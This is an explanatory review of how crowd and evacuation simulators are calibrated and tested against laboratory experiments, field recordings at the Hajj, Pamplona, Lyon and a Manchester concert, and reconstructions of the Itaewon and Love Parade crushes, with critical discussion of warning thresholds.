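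### Experiments with volunteers

The data for such comparisons come mostly from laboratories. Volunteers wear caps, often with printed codes, and overhead cameras track their heads. According to *Continuity equation and fundamental diagram of pedestrians* (2024), the position error is zero directly below the camera and typically about ten centimetres at the edge of the picture. Researchers calculate density, speed and flow from the tracks.

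The simplest experiment is single-file walking. In 2005, Armin Seyfried and colleagues in Germany published results from groups of up to 34 people walking round a 17.3-metre loop, at densities of up to about two people per metre. Each walker took up 0.36 metres of the line when standing still and about 1.06 metres more for every metre per second of speed. Modellers like this result because it isolates how people keep their distance from the person in front, but it leaves out sideways movement and interactions.

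Bottleneck experiments add competition for space. Seyfried's group sent up to 60 people through openings 0.8 to 1.2 metres wide and found that flow grew in proportion to width. *Hybrid Machine Learning and Physics-based Modelling of Pedestrian Pushing Behaviours at Bottlenecks* (Xu, Üsten and colleagues, 2024) describes a later series, run at the University of Wuppertal in January 2018, that looked at the crowd in front of the opening. Participants walked down a corridor between 1.2 and 5.6 metres wide to a gate half a metre wide. Each width was tested twice, and in one run participants were told that those who got in earlier would benefit more. Trained observers rated each person in the videos, second by second, as falling behind, just walking, pushing mildly or pushing strongly. People pushed more when they had a reason to hurry, and also when the corridor was wider. Widening the approach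 to a gate to make room may therefore lead people to push more, which a model with fixed walking rules would not capture.

In a widely used experiment on two-way traffic, the Jülich research centre sent people into an eight-metre corridor from both ends and varied the density by changing the corridor and entrance widths. Liang and Lee (2026), in *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach*, examined 30 encounters between pairs of people in videos of the experiment and found that they avoided each other by turning aside. This sidestepping produces the lanes that form in two-way crowds. In 2012, Zhang and colleagues in the same research group reported that one-way streams reach a clearly higher maximum flow than two-way streams, so a ramp used as both entrance and exit needs its own capacity figure.

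Pushing experiments come closest to reproducing the mechanics of a crush. Feldmann and Adrian (2023), in *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people*, recruited 14 volunteers aged 19 to 55 and stood them in rows of five. A researcher swung a suspended punching bag into the back of the last person. Sensors recorded the force at the bag and at a wall in front of the row, while motion-capture suits recorded how each body moved. The analysis covers 97 pushes, 42 without the wall and 55 with it.

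When the five volunteers stood with no gap between them, every push moved the whole row. Moving the whole row took an impulse of more than 75 newton-seconds at elbow distance (enough to change the speed of a 75-kilogram person by one metre per second) and 90 at arm's length. Without the wall, stronger pushes travelled further, up to about three metres, where they reached the end of the row. Models of packed crowds need such measurements, but these come from a single row with nobody alongside. Feldmann and Adrian also left out the pushes in which people stood relaxed, because volunteers interpreted that instruction differently, although a tired festival crowd may stand that way.

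### Why laboratories stop short of dangerous densities

Feldmann and Adrian covered the floor with martial-arts mats. Participants confirmed that they were fit enough and gave written consent. They could stop or skip a trial at any time without giving a reason, and some asked to skip runs. The researchers suspect that the person with the punching bag pushed more gently, without noticing, when there was a wall to hit.

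Laboratory experiments limit crowd density mostly because volunteers have the right to stop at any time. At seven people per square metre, a volunteer who wants to stop has nowhere to go. An experimenter can call a halt, but a packed crowd takes time to loosen, and people at the back may keep pushing until they notice. Researchers may briefly squeeze volunteers in front of a gate, but it would be unacceptable to hold them under a load that stops their breathing to find out how long they last.

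The choice of volunteers further limits the evidence. Laboratories recruit healthy adults who expect to be pushed, while real crowds include children, older people and people who have been standing for hours. Women and people of smaller build were over-represented among the dead at Itaewon, and safe experimental loads would have to be lowest for them. Models therefore extrapolate from laboratory data in the conditions where planners most need an answer. Data from above the laboratory range have to come from video of real crowds.

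### Carrying a calibration to another place

A model tuned on one experiment may fail on another even at moderate densities. One way to estimate the error is to compare two standard references for the flow along a corridor, measured in people per metre of width per second. The ship guidelines use a 1995 fire engineering handbook, and RiMEA's test uses Weidmann's curve.

| Density (people per m²) | Ship guidelines | Weidmann's curve |
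|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.9 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The two are identical for people walking freely and differ by about six per cent near maximum flow. At 3.5 people per square metre, however, Weidmann's figure is more than two and a half times the other, so a corridor four metres wide would pass about 197 people a minute by his figure and 77 by the other. A developer could calibrate a simulator to either and call it consistent with the literature.

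*Predicting Pedestrian Flow* (Davidich and Köster, 2013) compared textbook values with video from a major German railway station. Afternoon passengers with a clear path walked at 1.04 metres per second on average, 22 per cent slower than the usual 1.34. At that speed, a 40-metre corridor takes 38 seconds, while RiMEA's version of the corridor test allows 26 to 34. The measured flow differed from Weidmann's curve by up to 0.4 people per metre per second, at a density where the curve gives about 1.0. These differences apply to ordinary walking, since density at the station never exceeded one person per square metre.

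Calibrating the simulator on the station video made it reproduce the density there much better. The comparison used the same station scene, so this is a retrospective fit. The simulation was most sensitive to where passengers were heading, when they appeared and how fast they walked on average. Two of these inputs describe that station's passengers and timetable, so a planner would have to estimate them again for every event.

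Ronchi, Corbetta and colleagues (2019) report in *New approaches to evacuation modelling for fire safety engineering applications* that findings from psychological experiments in isolated, controlled settings are also hard to turn into predictions of behaviour in a fire without further validation studies. It would help to tune a model on one laboratory experiment, run it unchanged on another at higher density, and report the error, but the standard tests do not require this.

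### Blind and informed predictions

A blind prediction, made before the modellers know the result, is the clearest test of how well a model can forecast a future event. Crowd research seems to lack good comparisons between blind predictions and predictions the same modellers made after they knew the result, so the evidence here is indirect and comes from building evacuations.

The Paris office drill allows a rough comparison between a hand calculation and computer programs. The hand calculation, made under French fire rules, used no observations of how people walked that day and underestimated the total time by 58 per cent. The programs used the head counts and walking speeds from the drill and overestimated the total time by 7 to 81 per cent. Their average error for individual staircases ranged from 8 to 58 per cent, depending on the program.

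Neither set of results was strictly blind, because the drill was already over. The programs also differ from the hand calculation in more than their inputs, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the observed speeds helped. It does suggest that forecasts can have large errors even given the crowd's size and speed, which no event planner knows in advance. The forecasts were too slow, which costs money but is the safer error for a fire, because a forecast that is too fast can lead to deaths.

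### Models trained on laboratory data

Machine learning allows a cleaner measurement of how much hindsight improves predictions. Xu and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the Wuppertal pushing ratings. About a third of the 299,825 observations were of people pushing. The model used the distance, density, speed and pushing intensity of the neighbours in each direction to predict whether a person would push about a second later.

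The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 per cent of the participants and tested them on the rest. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision into one number between zero and one, and averaged it over pushing and not pushing. The best classifier reached 0.758. Always answering "not pushing" would score about 0.41, so the model had learned to tell the two apart to some extent. It was much better at recognising people who did not push (0.892) than people who did (0.624).

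In a second version, the classifier also received each person's "free pushing intensity", which is meant to capture personality. The average score rose to 0.872 and the score for pushing to 0.829. But this intensity is the person's average pushing over the whole run, including the moments the classifier has to predict, so it could not be known while people were still walking towards the gate. Much of the improvement may therefore come from information about the behaviour being predicted, although Xu and colleagues read it as confirmation that personal tendencies matter. Both explanations can be true, and measuring each person's pushing tendency in an earlier run would separate the two effects.

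The data split also makes the test easier than a new event would be, because people in the test set took part in the same runs as those in the training set, often standing next to them. A harder test would train on the narrower corridors and predict the widest one, or leave out every run with hurried participants. Xu and colleagues built the classifier into a physics-based simulation that switches each simulated person between two styles of movement. The simulation reproduces the dynamics of the experiments, using pushing tendencies taken from them. The classifier predicts 1 to 1.6 seconds ahead.

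Neural networks trained on walking tracks often predict positions more accurately than social force or grid models, but their simulated people can walk through each other. Liang and Lee cite collision rates for earlier models above 30 per cent in one-way flows and 50 per cent in two-way flows, so a model with a small average position error can still produce an impossible crowd. In their own model, one network proposes each person's next velocity while a second tries to tell the proposals from real data. The training also penalises courses that would hit somebody coming the other way. Such collisions fell to about the level in controlled experiments, and lanes formed in the simulated corridor. The penalty suits a corridor where people can still step aside, but it has the same weakness in a packed crowd as the velocity-based models.

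### What a pass certifies

A simulator that passes the usual tests moves people at the speeds the user sets, keeps them inside the walls, sends them to the right exits and slows them down in crowded areas. If it also does well on ISO's nine comparisons with data, there is fair evidence that its evacuation times are accurate for buildings like those in the data. These tests are useful to planners because a program that fails at a corner or a staircase will also get the queue wrong.

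The German standard DIN 18009-2, published in 2022 and derived partly from RiMEA, has a similar range. Kneidl and Seyfried (2024), in *DIN 18009-2*, explain that its methods essentially calculate evacuation times and the congestion that regular streams of pedestrians cause, and that it gives no value at which congestion becomes unacceptable. The ship guidelines give a value of 3.5 people per square metre, but it marks congestion along an escape route, not a risk of injury. Smažinka, Kavan and colleagues (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Review of Evacuation Simulation Tools*, rate Pathfinder, MassMotion and LEGION, the programs most common in event and station planning, high for ease of use but at most moderate for calibration and validation support. They rate buildingEXODUS and FDS+Evac higher for that support but lower for ease of use.

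These experiments and tests do not measure whether a program can detect danger in a packed crowd. The Siemens simulator that passed all 14 RiMEA tests is a cellular automaton, so it cannot represent people being compressed or falling, and none of the tests required it to.

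## Measurements of real crowds at dangerous density

Evidence about packed crowds has to come from cameras above real crowds. Such field studies are rare, partly because it is hard to collect data from dense crowds, as Chatagnon and colleagues note in their review. These studies may show the density at which a crowd becomes dangerous, which a planner could compare with a simulated density months before an event. They may also reveal warning signs that appear on the day.

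### The crowd at the Jamarat Bridge

The best-known measurements come from the disaster at the Jamarat Bridge on 12 January 2006, where a camera on a 35-metre pole filmed the crowd in front of the 44-metre-wide entrance. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen analysed the footage from 11:45 to 12:30. Their software tracked heads from frame to frame in an area of 20 by 14 metres, which gave more than 30 million pairs of positions and velocities.

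The pilgrims walked steadily until 11:53. Then the flow dropped below 0.8 people per metre of width per second, and stop-and-go waves began travelling backwards through the crowd. *Crowd turbulence* (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007) reports that the waves came about every 45 seconds for more than 20 minutes. At about 12:19 the motion became irregular. People stood so close together that the crowd carried them in all directions against their will, sometimes by 12 metres or more. Some stumbled, and the people behind them could not stop. The crush began at 12:28, on flat and practically open ground with no significant opposing flow.

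These measurements contradict the flow curves that planners use. On Weidmann's curve, walking speed falls to zero at 5.4 people per square metre, but the pilgrims kept moving at local densities of ten. When the average density was six, local densities reached nine or more and people still advanced at about 0.3 metres per second. Above a local density of six, the local flow fell to a third or less of its earlier value. Fewer people then left the area than entered it, so the density rose further.

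Body size and walking habits explain part of the gap. In *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety*, Johansson, Helbing and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form as Weidmann's to the same pilgrims. They got a free walking speed of 0.60 metres per second, less than half his value, and a standstill density of 10.8 people per square metre. They warn that data from the Hajj do not carry over directly to Western Europe, or the other way round. Using a danger level from Mina to plan a European festival is the kind of transfer that has already failed for ordinary walking at a German railway station.

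### Crowd pressure as an alarm

Density was a poor guide to where the accident would start. Johansson and colleagues found that at a certain time it was high almost everywhere in the picture, so an alarm based on it would have sounded continuously without showing security forces where to go. Helbing and colleagues therefore proposed crowd pressure, which is density multiplied by the variance of velocity. It is high where people are packed closely together and move at different speeds or in different directions. With density in people per square metre and velocity in metres per second, its unit is s⁻². Crowd pressure is not a force, although Helbing and colleagues think the force on people's bodies probably rises with it.

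The irregular motion, called crowd turbulence, set in when the pressure passed 0.02 s⁻². At six people per square metre, velocities at that pressure typically differ from the average by only about six centimetres per second. The pressure kept rising, and the crush began when it peaked, about ten minutes after the turbulence started. *Crowd turbulence* instead measures the size of sudden displacements and the spread of speeds, and puts the first warning signs slightly earlier, at 12:16. The drop in flow came more than half an hour before the crush, and a guard could have spotted the resulting waves by playing the video at ten times its normal speed.

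*The Impact of Position Errors on Crowd Simulation* (Zhang, Lai and Miranskyy, 2018) gives a second threshold, with turbulence starting at 0.02 s⁻² and a "stampede" at 0.04 s⁻². The paper attributes both figures to the Hajj study, but the text of that study gives only the lower one and says that the accident began at the peak. The higher figure therefore seems to be the height of the peak on that day. If so, it describes one crush, and a crush elsewhere could begin at half or twice that value.

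The lower threshold also rests on little evidence. Its value depends on the size of the circle used to calculate local densities and velocities, as Johansson and colleagues point out, so a camera system with other settings needs a different threshold. The researchers chose it after the disaster, from footage of it, and could compare it only with the previous year's pilgrimage at the same spot, when the pressure stayed lower and no accident happened. The following Hajj also passed safely, but it doesn't test the threshold because the authorities had by then redesigned the plaza and made the streets one-way.

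The rise in pressure over time is better evidence for forecasting than the map showing the highest pressure where the accident began. A live system could have calculated each pressure value as it occurred. The map averages the whole period from 11:45 to 12:30, which includes the first two minutes of the crush, so nobody could have drawn it beforehand.

Whether the 0.04 threshold could work in practice depends on the accuracy of the position data. Zhang and colleagues simulated a crowd on a simplified Jamarat Bridge and used the threshold as one of three alarm rules, along with a density of seven people per square metre and a force of 4,500 newtons. They then added errors to everyone's position to mimic satellite navigation. The probability of a simulated stampede changed significantly as the errors grew, and standard filtering did not remove the effect. Smartphones typically locate people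 to within about five metres, and less accurately near buildings, whereas the Hajj study measured local conditions over a radius of about one metre.

### The crowd that packs itself every July

The San Fermín festival in Pamplona opens at noon every 6 July with a ceremony called the Chupinazo. More than 5,000 people gather for it in a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. The crowd becomes extremely dense at a known place and time, which researchers need but almost never get. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the ceremony from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024, in two sunny years and two rainy ones.

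A neural network found the heads in each picture, and its counts differed from manual ones by less than five per cent. To measure the crowd's movement without tracking individuals, the researchers divided each picture into windows about 1.5 metres across and recorded how the image shifted in each window over half a second. They could measure density in every year except 2019, when the images were not good enough.

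The average density rose steadily over the hour before the opening to nearly six people per square metre, with local values of up to nine. People's movements stayed small until about 30 minutes before the opening, when the average density passed 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre and the crowd started to heave. The movements then kept growing, with bursts of stronger motion. Groups of several hundred people, which can weigh more than ten tonnes, moved together without anyone directing them.

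Gu and colleagues found a rhythm in the crowd's seemingly chaotic motion. When they split the velocity at each point into its component frequencies, there was a clear peak at a period of about 18 seconds. No sound or signal in the square set this rhythm, and it is far slower than any movement of a single body. The direction of motion oscillated but the speed did not, which means people moved in small orbits rather than swaying back and forth. Clockwise and anticlockwise orbits were equally common.

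They also found no relation between local speed and local density, and conclude that the fundamental diagram does not apply to such a crowd. In the Hajj data, however, average speed did fall as density rose. The reason may be that the pilgrims were walking to a bridge, while the festival crowd was waiting. Continuum models that calculate speed from such a diagram, like the queue model described earlier, would therefore have no sound basis for the last half hour in Pamplona.

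### Why a packed crowd might circle

Gu and colleagues explain the orbits without assuming anything about what people want. They treat the crowd as a single mass that obeys Newton's second law:

acceleration = propulsion − drag − confinement

All three terms are forces divided by mass. Drag is the ordinary friction that slows a moving crowd. Confinement pulls the crowd back like a spring when it moves off centre, because the walls and the people against them resist. Propulsion is the force people produce by pushing on the ground with their feet, whether they mean to or not.

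The crowd's motion changes the propulsion in two ways. The propulsion tends to line up with the direction the crowd is already moving, as a windsock lines up with the wind, and this strengthens any movement. It also tends to turn away from that direction, which the researchers compare to a weathercock. While drag and confinement are strong enough, a small push dies out. Once the windsock effect outweighs them, standing still becomes unstable and the crowd starts to move. The propulsion then keeps turning away from the motion while the motion keeps following the propulsion, so both go round in a circle, in a direction that depends on the starting conditions. Physicists call a force at right angles to a displacement "odd", which is why the researchers use the phrase "odd friction".

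If this explanation is right, a narrower crowd should circle faster, with a period proportional to its width. After the opening, a security team splits the crowd in two, which reduces its width from 23 metres to about ten. The rule gives a ten-metre crowd a period of roughly eight seconds, and the halves did oscillate faster by about the predicted amount.

The theory does not predict the density at which a crowd reaches the tipping point, so the figure of four people per square metre comes only from measurement. It also leaves open what people's bodies are doing to produce the circling, since the balance model by Chatagnon and colleagues, described earlier, produces circling too. A planner needs to know which mechanism is at work to tell whether the tipping point would be the same for an older or more tired crowd.

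### From oscillations to a warning

The proposed alarm is based on these measurements. A camera films the crowd, a computer repeatedly calculates the frequencies in its motion, and stewards get a warning when a peak appears away from zero. The system doesn't have to detect or track individual people, and Gu and colleagues report that the peak is clear while people are still moving by less than the width of a body.

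In Pamplona, this would have given nearly half an hour's warning before the density peaked, minus a few minutes for the calculation, which used three-minute stretches of video. The lead time depends on how fast the place fills. In the hypothetical queue described earlier, where the waiting area gains 80 people a minute, the average density rises from four to six in 15 minutes. A narrow street could fill faster.

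The researchers tested whether the finding held elsewhere using public footage of the 2010 Love Parade. They chose two clips, of 102 and 25 seconds, in which the crowd moved strongly. After they adjusted for the width of the space, about 11 metres, the frequencies matched those in Pamplona, and again it was the direction that oscillated. They estimated the density at 8 ± 1 people per square metre.

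This result is useful because the two crowds had gathered for different reasons and 21 people were about to die in one of them, but it is a limited check. The density estimate comes from one hand-marked image in the shorter clip, scaled by shoulder width, and the other clip was too blurred for any estimate. The researchers could not correct for the cameras' perspective. By the width rule, one orbit takes about 8.5 seconds, so the shorter clip contains only three orbits. Most importantly, the researchers picked clips that already showed large movements. The comparison supports the claim that violent motion in a confined crowd takes the form of orbits, but it cannot show that the orbits began at four people per square metre in Duisburg or that an alarm would have sounded in time.

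The 2024 repeat is stronger evidence in one respect, because the team had already described the tipping point in the paper it submitted that March. It then filmed the ceremony in July and found the same pattern. That comes close to a blind prediction, although for the same square and event.

Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) reports that nobody has recorded a serious injury at the San Fermín opening ceremony in more than a century. A forecast of deaths based on the oscillations would have been wrong in all four years measured. The article suggests that people avoid serious injury because side streets let them escape when the crowd presses towards the edge of the square, while the Love Parade crowd stood in an enclosed entrance with few ways out.

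Crowd pressure would probably have given the same false alarms. Gu and colleagues plot average squared speed in units of 0.01 m²/s². At six people per square metre, just one of these units corresponds to a crowd pressure of 0.06 s⁻², above both of the figures from the Hajj. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured velocity differently. In Pamplona, the velocity error in a single window was 5 to 10 centimetres per second, about as large as the velocity differences that the Hajj threshold is meant to detect.

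For planning, the measurements are most useful when combined with a site plan. A simulation may show months ahead that a square will exceed four people per square metre, and the site plan shows whether people at the edge will have anywhere to go. Neither step requires forecasting the oscillations.

### What the referees objected to

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, the most sceptical of the three referees praised the data but wrote that the conclusions rested on a single scenario, and that studies of the Hajj and the Love Parade had already described similar motion. The researchers responded in part with the Love Parade comparison and the 2024 footage. They also argued that nobody had shown before that the motion was periodic and circular, and that these properties rule out calling it turbulence.

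The referee accepted most of the technical changes but still found the theory unconvincing. People keep entering from the side streets, and the referee suggested that those already in the square might shift to fill small gaps and set off a chain reaction. Another referee had wondered whether the inflow drove the motion. The researchers replied that, to drive the motion, the inflow would have to be periodic, and the speed would then oscillate too, which it did not. This is a good argument against the idea that a steady stream of newcomers pushes the crowd around, but it less clearly rules out the chain reaction, which might have its own rhythm.

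The sceptical referee also wanted "prediction" removed from the title, because the manuscript did not discuss prediction, which "might not even be possible", and the published title omits the word. The abstract still describes a procedure that "could help anticipate" the motion, which is fair wording for an untested alarm.

A referee who recommended publication raised the most important objection for forecasting. In a 2013 experiment, up to 600 people stood in an area of ten by ten metres, reaching a density of about six people per square metre, and no oscillations appeared. The researchers agreed that density is not the only factor and that "dense crowds do not have to oscillate". The Pamplona crowd stops moving when the mayor comes out onto the balcony. A forecast density above four people per square metre therefore means that large collective movements are possible, but whether they happen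 also depends on the crowd's mood and what it is waiting for.

One referee hoped that the team would release its raw videos. The team published its code and the data behind its graphs but withheld the videos because they show identifiable people, and it pointed out that anyone can film the next ceremony. Another group could do so and choose its own alarm settings before July.

### One second of warning at a concert

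In *Can high-density human collective motion be forecasted by spatiotemporal fluctuations?*, Bottinelli and Silverberg (2018) had earlier tried to forecast a single wave, using security-camera footage of an Oasis concert in Manchester in July 2005 attended by about 60,000 people. For about 23 seconds, the people in view jostled in apparently random directions. Then a wave of compression moved towards the stage, hit the barrier and partly bounced back.

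They laid a grid of 556 points over the picture and measured the crowd's motion at each point from frame to frame. From the 23 seconds before the wave, they calculated which points tended to move together. This separates the jostling into patterns called modes, a method physicists use for shaken grains. The strongest mode represents the collective movement the crowd makes most readily, and it closely matched the path the wave then took. The share of the motion that followed each mode also changed in a characteristic way about one second before the wave appeared.

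The match with the path is the more interesting result because it suggests that ordinary jostling contains information about where a wave will travel. A second is too short to warn anyone, and even that overstates the warning time, because the wave formed outside the camera's view and the signal came only before it entered the picture. A camera further back might have captured the wave earlier without any calculation.

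Bottinelli and Silverberg describe the warning as retrospective. They calculated the modes from all the footage up to the wave's appearance, including the second that contained the signal, and had 42 seconds of usable video in total. The strongest mode had spiked twice before, about 6 and 18 seconds into the footage, when around 20 people surged towards the stage but no large wave was visible. An alarm based on that mode alone would have sounded three times for one wave. The researchers suggest that these surges fed energy into the crowd and led up to the wave, but one recording cannot show whether that happens regularly.

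### The Lyon Festival of Lights

The recordings from Mina, Pamplona and Manchester cover crowds that were already packed. Planners focus more on the earlier stage, when people are still walking and a route or gate can still be changed. Dufour, Dang and colleagues (2024) filmed that stage at the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon. *Dense Crowd Dynamics and Pedestrian Trajectories* provides about 7,000 individual walking tracks, the outline of the obstacles in the square and counts of people leaving. Densities reach four people per square metre, and the researchers deliberately left out extreme densities above eight. The street scenes in the widely used ETH and UCY datasets contain only 0.1 to 0.5 people per square metre.

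Most of the data come from the Place des Terreaux, where a light show of six and a half minutes repeats all evening. Gatekeepers close a barrier before each show to keep the square at about two thirds of its capacity. In one snapshot just after a show, the researchers counted 4,081 people. The average density was less than one person per square metre, but the local density near the fountain reached four. A simulation that reported only the average would not have shown the crowded area. The difference between local and average density also matters when planners use the Pamplona threshold of four people per square metre, which is an average over most of a square.

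Walking speeds in Lyon varied widely at each density. The fastest walkers roughly followed Weidmann's curve, but many people moved more slowly or stood still, often because they were chatting or keeping pace with a group. A simulator that gives everybody the speed on the curve, and so leaves out people in no hurry to leave, would therefore empty the square too quickly.

The researchers also sent 24 students through the crowd with stopwatches to record every hard bump. The 16 usable counts ranged from almost none to about 100, though the students may not have agreed on what counted as a hard bump. The bumps clustered at the entrance and exit. Dufour and colleagues argue that such frequent contact casts doubt on models in which people never collide. They also doubt models that give contact forces a strong role below four people per square metre.

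The researchers propose the data as a benchmark for crowd models. The square suits this because the flows in and out looked much the same after every show. A modeller could tune a simulator on one show and predict the next, starting with the 3,833 people they counted leaving through the two main exits in about six and a half minutes.

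## Simulations of past disasters

A disaster happens only once, unlike the light show in Lyon, so a simulation of it can only be fitted to what already happened. Researchers still build such simulations, partly to find out whether a different plan would have saved lives. Several teams have simulated the Itaewon crush of October 2022.

### Itaewon as a fluid

Seoul's city government uses mobile phone signals to estimate how many people are in each part of the city. *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster* (Liang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses these estimates for the evening of the disaster. An estimated 38,000-plus people were in the neighbourhood, over three times the October average. The number was 380 per cent above the monthly average in one of the neighbourhood's three areas and 650 per cent above it in another.

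The simulation covers an H-shaped site of 104 by 61 metres, with two parallel streets joined by a sloping alley that averages less than four metres wide. The researchers divided the site into half-metre squares and simulated six streams of people, one in each direction along each street and the alley. Their continuum model gives each stream its own density and velocity in every square. People adjust their speed towards the one they prefer at the current density. Once bodies touch, the slope pulls people downhill, and the force from those pushing behind builds up along the alley.

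Around the time of the crush, density in the simulated alley averaged 7.57 people per square metre, with a maximum of 9.95. The contact force averaged 1,063 newtons per metre and peaked at 1,961. Liang and colleagues call this force "crowd pressure", but it is a physical push, unlike the Jamarat Bridge warning measure of the same name. They cite crush-barrier tests in which a prolonged load of about 1,000 newtons per metre caused significant discomfort.

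These densities agree with those from the official investigation. South Korea's National Forensic Service used security footage and its own simulations to estimate a density of about eight people per square metre at 10:15 p.m., according to Khaosod English's *S. Korean Police Seek Manslaughter Charges Over Deadly Crush* (2023). Ten minutes later, the density was 10.74 people per square metre, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Probe into Itaewon crush wrapped up; 23 execs referred to prosec* (2023).

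The simulated forces agree much less well with the investigators' estimates. Kim and Lee (2023) report in *Police refer 23 people to prosecution after investigating Itaewon crowd crush* that the investigators put the average force on a person at 224 to 560 kilograms, or roughly 2,200 to 5,500 newtons. If the simulated force acts across half a metre of body width, it averages about 530 newtons and peaks at about 980. This conversion is rough because the investigators did not explain which part of the body their figure refers to, but even their lowest value is more than twice the simulated peak.

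The simulation is a fluid model on a flat grid, so it also leaves out how the crush developed, with people falling and piling up. Police found that a first fall at about 10:15 p.m. led to four more behind it, while people at the top of the alley kept pushing down for ten minutes. More than 300 victims ended up in an area of 18.24 square metres, or over 16 people per square metre, which is possible only if they lay on top of one another.

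### What the researchers had to assume

Liang and colleagues chose most of the inputs from earlier studies or by judgement.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Streets, walls and exits | H-shaped site | Official report |
| People arriving | Raised or lowered until the streets are congested | Automatic rule, no counts |
| Density at which bodies start to press | 6 per m² | Experiments that gave about 5 to 8 |
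| Density at which turbulence starts | 8 per m² | Observations of about 7 to 12 |
| Maximum density | 10 per m² | Earlier disasters, with about 10 to 14 |
| Speed of waves through the crowd | 0.6 m/s | Chosen for stability, as no experiments existed |
| Time people take to adjust their speed | 5 seconds when calm, 0.5 in full panic | Assumption |
| Panic in the alley | Rises from 0 to 1 over four hours | Researchers' curve, based on police calls |

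The arrival rule matters most. The program checks the density just outside each entrance to the site, and lets in more people if the density is below a set level and fewer if it is above. The researchers chose this method because nobody had counted the people entering the streets. The rule doesn't use the phone data. It adds people until the streets are congested, so it would fill the alley even on a quiet day. It therefore measures how much the streets can hold, and Liang and colleagues describe it as a way to estimate the capacity of the network.

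The maximum density of ten also weakens the most striking result, the peak of 9.95, which shows that the simulated crowd packed almost as tightly as the researchers thought possible. The peak might well have been higher if they had set the maximum at 12 or 14, as their own sources would have allowed.

The timing of the danger in the simulation depends largely on the panic level the researchers set for each hour. The simulated alley passed seven people per square metre soon after the simulation's 6:34 p.m. start, nearly four hours before people died. The researchers set panic at zero for the first hour, let it rise to 0.7 during the second, held it there for the third and raised it to one during the fourth. Their equations multiply the pushing that builds up in the crowd by this number, so at zero panic there is no contact force, however dense the crowd. At 8:09 p.m. some simulated people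 felt about 300 newtons per metre, and the force peaked only as panic approached one.

Eleven calls to the police about overcrowding guided the shape of the curve. One caller reported at 6:34 p.m. that people risked being crushed, and another at 8:09 p.m. that people were pushing, falling and getting hurt. Both calls describe a dangerous crowd, but they fit equally well with a crowd that had not panicked. A planner working in September would have had neither the calls nor the curve. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted magnitudes may be inaccurate and that the real arrivals may have differed from those they used. They suggest developing the method into a real-time tool.

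### Would a one-way alley have helped?

Liang and colleagues then simulated making the alley one-way by sending everyone who would have walked down it from the north street out through an exit on that street instead. With the same arrivals as before, the highest density in the alley was 2.86 people per square metre.

The researchers also reran the arrival rule with the one-way alley in place. It admitted 25 to 62 per cent more people than in the original simulation, and the alley filled to a similar degree during the first 50 minutes. But the contact force peaked at 499 newtons per metre, about a quarter of the original figure.

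The direction of this result is believable. Both simulations use the same assumptions, so some of their errors cancel, and laboratory experiments have shown that one-way streams reach a higher flow than two-way streams. The size of the effect is much less certain because it depends on the invented arrivals and the panic curve. The test also assumes that everybody obeys the diversion and that the streets beyond the edge of the model can take the extra people.

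The paper names several other causes of the disaster, including darkness, the slope and the decision to let the crowd walk on the roadway of the south street from 6:30 p.m. None of the three scenarios varies them, so the evidence for them comes from the records of the night rather than the simulation.

### Other models of the same alley

Hwang and Kim (2025), in *Virtual Reenactment of the Itaewon Crowd Crush using Kinodynamic Simulation*, used a three-dimensional scan of the Itaewon alley, which is 3.2 to 5.0 metres wide and slopes at 9 to 11 degrees. Below four people per square metre, their simulated people choose their own way and avoid collisions. From four upwards they move like particles in a liquid, and from 12 they can no longer control their movement. When the contact force on someone who has lost control passes 4,000 newtons, the program models that person as a jointed body that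 can fall and knock others over. Hwang and Kim report that the simulation accurately reproduces the security camera footage.

A Chinese study, *Study on Formation Process and Element for Crowd Congestion in Irregular Passages*, used the social force model in the commercial program AnyLogic. It attributes the congestion to the alley's capacity, its irregular shape, and falls when many people walk through.

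All of these simulations produce a severe jam in the right place, but for different reasons. Liang and colleagues' simulation needs two opposing streams and rising panic, and nobody falls in it. Hwang and Kim's needs a liquid-like crowd and falling bodies. One of the two caps density at ten people per square metre, while in the other people still move at 11. Reproducing the disaster therefore does not show which mechanism caused it, and planners need to know the mechanism to prevent the next crush.

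### The Love Parade

The 2010 Love Parade left more material, including surveillance videos, planning documents and a log kept by the city. Pretorius, Gwynne and Galea (2015), in *Large crowd modelling*, used such observations to set up the simulation program buildingEXODUS. Because the program's grid caps density, they combined flow with the use of space to indicate where dangerous densities might begin. They concluded that the program can broadly reproduce key features of the crowd "if representative assumptions are implemented". Meeting that condition is the main difficulty for a forecast, because their assumptions came from studying the event itself.

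In *Assessing crowd management strategies for the 2010 Love Parade disaster* (2020), Zhao, Thrash and colleagues built a social force simulation of the period from 3:20 to 4:40 p.m. They used videos to estimate how many people came and went, and placed the fences and police cordons where they had stood. They then tested nine changes to the plan, running each version ten times. As a proxy for casualties, they counted "danger zones" with more than four or six people per square metre. The table gives averages for some of the versions.

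| Version | Danger zones above 4 per m² | Danger zones above 6 per m² | People who got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the day | 358 | 29 | 13 |
| No police cordons | 192 | 1 | 9 |
| No fences, cordons kept | 392 | 20 | 18 |
| Side ramp open, cordons kept | 189 | 16 | 29 |
| Entry and exit separated, cordons kept | 0 | 0 | 10,581 |
| Extra exit, no cordons | 0 | 0 | 18,926 |

Zhao and colleagues write that every alternative did better than the original on every measure, but some of their own averages contradict this. For example, removing the fences but keeping the cordons produced, on average, more zones with over four people per square metre than the original. The big gains came from separating the streams or opening another exit.

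In the simulation of the actual day, an average of only 13 people got through in 80 minutes. The two streams seem to have deadlocked, which happens easily when simulated people cannot turn sideways to squeeze past each other. Any plan that breaks the deadlock therefore looks far better, so the difference between 13 and 18,926 probably exaggerates what an extra exit would have achieved.

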